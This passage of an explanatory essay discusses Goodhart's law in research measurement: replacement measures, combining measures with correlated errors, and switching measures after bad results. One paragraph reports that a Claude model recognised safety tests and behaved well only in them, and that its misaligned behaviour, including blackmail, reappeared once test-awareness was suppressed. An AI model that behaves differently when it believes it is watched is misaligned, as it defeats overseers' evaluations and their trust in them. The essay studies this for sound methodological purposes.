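| No measure tracks the goal, but she can examine the results herself | Judge the work directly | Slow, and open to her own bias |

The physics project needs a replacement measure. The researcher can switch to pairs of answers matched for length and formatting, and score both her original program and the winner on them. If the winner's lead shrinks from 13 points to 1, her search mostly found programs that reward tidiness.

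Sometimes a researcher can remove the distortion and keep the measure. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team measured how the model's internal activity differed between two contrasting prompts and subtracted that difference, which made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

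Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though it thinks this unlikely. Several other corrections also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring back blackmail, one of the main kinds of misbehaviour. Choosing whichever correction produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the measured rate would then have depended on that choice as well as on the model. A researcher who adjusts a measure until it gives the answer she expects has the same problem.

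Judging the work directly is better for finding large problems than for measuring small differences. If a researcher reads 50 of a program's verdicts and finds 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. She couldn't detect a three-point improvement, but she would probably notice if the program was rewarding tidiness.

She can also stop using a number as a target and keep it as a warning. Manheim compares such a number to engine noise, which is very useful for noticing that a car has a problem but rarely enough to identify it. The reader of papers could keep her log, set no target, and look into any month when the count drops sharply. But such numbers tend to turn back into targets. British schools adopted a reading check designed to find children who needed help, and it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

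### Adding measures with different errors

Combining measures reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose she averages k measures whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another. The share of a high score that she should believe becomes

λ = var(G) / (var(G) + var(X) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If the goal and the error have equal variance, one measure gives a λ of 0.5, and the best of 100 variants has an expected true value of 1.8. Four measures with independent errors raise λ to 0.8 and the expected true value to 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four measures raise λ to only 0.62 and the expected true value to 2.0, and adding more measures can't raise λ above two-thirds.

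In the physics project, a second forum would add little if its strong students also write tidily. Textbook answers that are all equally neat would add more. The researcher can look for shared errors by checking whether the measures fail on the same cases, using cases where she knows the right answer.

Manheim makes a similar point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, so even a rough measure of time spent on art would relieve some of the pressure to cut it. But testing more subjects won't help if pupils cheat on tests. Each new measure also has its own weaknesses to look for, and having more measures makes it harder to know what to work on. If a researcher averages them into one score, the average can hide a disagreement between them that might have warned her of a fault.

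### Choosing the measure afterwards

Manheim also suggests deciding part of the measure only after the work is finished. A supervisor might announce five possible checks and decide at the end how much each one counts. Students can't tune their work to weights she hasn't chosen yet, and they know she may discard any check they have gamed. But feedback comes late, people may see the choice as unfair, and the supervisor could use it to justify a decision she has already made. Manheim therefore advises leaving only some parts of the measure open and having someone who isn't directly involved decide them.

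That advice matters even more to a researcher working alone, because she would be choosing the weights for her own results. She can instead list the five checks before she starts and have a colleague draw two at random when she finishes. This prevents her from tuning to a particular pair or choosing the pair that makes her results look best, but the two drawn may not be the most informative.

### Rejecting a measure because of its verdict

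A researcher who knows about Goodhart's law can use it to excuse any bad result. Suppose her new program scores three points lower than the old one, so she decides that the measure is "Goodharted" and looks for a better one. She will always find a real fault in the measure, because every proxy has some. She should ask whether the same fault would have bothered her if the score had gone up.

Switching measures after a bad result is a form of selection, like the forking paths in data analysis. Suppose a change does nothing, and a researcher has two measures with independent errors. If she uses only the first, the change will seem to help half the time. If she switches to the second whenever the first shows a loss, the change will seem to help three times in four. With a standard error of 2 points on each measure, she will report an average gain of 0.8 points from a useless change, even though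 both measures are unbiased.

Some objections to an unwelcome result are sound. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to standard methods. Kantamneni and Engels had used the same layer of the model for every task, and some of the concepts might not have had a simple form at that layer. Standard methods could still detect such concepts by combining many weak clues. Anyone could check this fault in the test's design without knowing which method won, whereas nobody can check a bare claim that the measure is Goodharted. The reader's objection also suggests a new experiment, in which every method gets a choice of layers. The person who replied agreed in principle but doubted that it would make much difference.

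DeepMind's switch is unlikely to have been motivated in this way, since the team had invested heavily in autoencoders and the results on the new measure were disappointing. Kantamneni and Engels likewise wrote that they "really wanted SAEs [sparse autoencoders] to win".

The word "Goodharting" can also hide a disagreement about goals. The commenter who cited Newton and Darwin wrote that most of the AI safety field was "Goodharting" on persuading politicians. Another replied that many people believe they can reduce the risk without first understanding intelligence in depth. Someone whose goal is better policy hasn't been misled by a proxy when she tries to persuade politicians. A critic who thinks she should have a different goal has to argue for that goal, because testing the measure won't settle the disagreement.

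### A rule set in advance

The researcher can guard against switching measures for the wrong reason by deciding beforehand what would make her switch. On her opening page, she has already named a result that would end her trust in the measure. She can add what will replace the measure and what she will do with her earlier results. For the physics project, she might have written, "If a program scores above 65% with the wording removed, I will change to matched pairs, rescore the original program and the current best, and report both measures."

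The result of a control triggers this rule, so it doesn't depend on which program is ahead. Rescoring both programs prevents her from comparing the new one's score on a measure that suits it with the old one's score on a measure that doesn't suit the old one.

Google DeepMind is more relaxed, and lets a researcher who has been exploring pick a proxy task that fits what she found. The risk is that some task will fit almost any finding by luck. One of the team's examples suggests that this is less of a concern when the search made no reference to the task. Researchers found autoencoder components that seemed to show whether a model recognised a name, then changed them to make the model invent facts or say "I don't know". The team admits that there are many ways to produce that effect by cheating, but found this case convincing because the search for the components had made no reference to the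 model's refusals. A researcher who did search with the task in mind should count the tasks she tried and test her claim on one she hasn't used.

When she finds a fault that she didn't foresee, she can describe it to a colleague without saying which program it favours, and let the colleague decide whether it is serious enough to justify changing the measure. If it is, she should treat the new measure's result as provisional until she has replicated it on fresh data.
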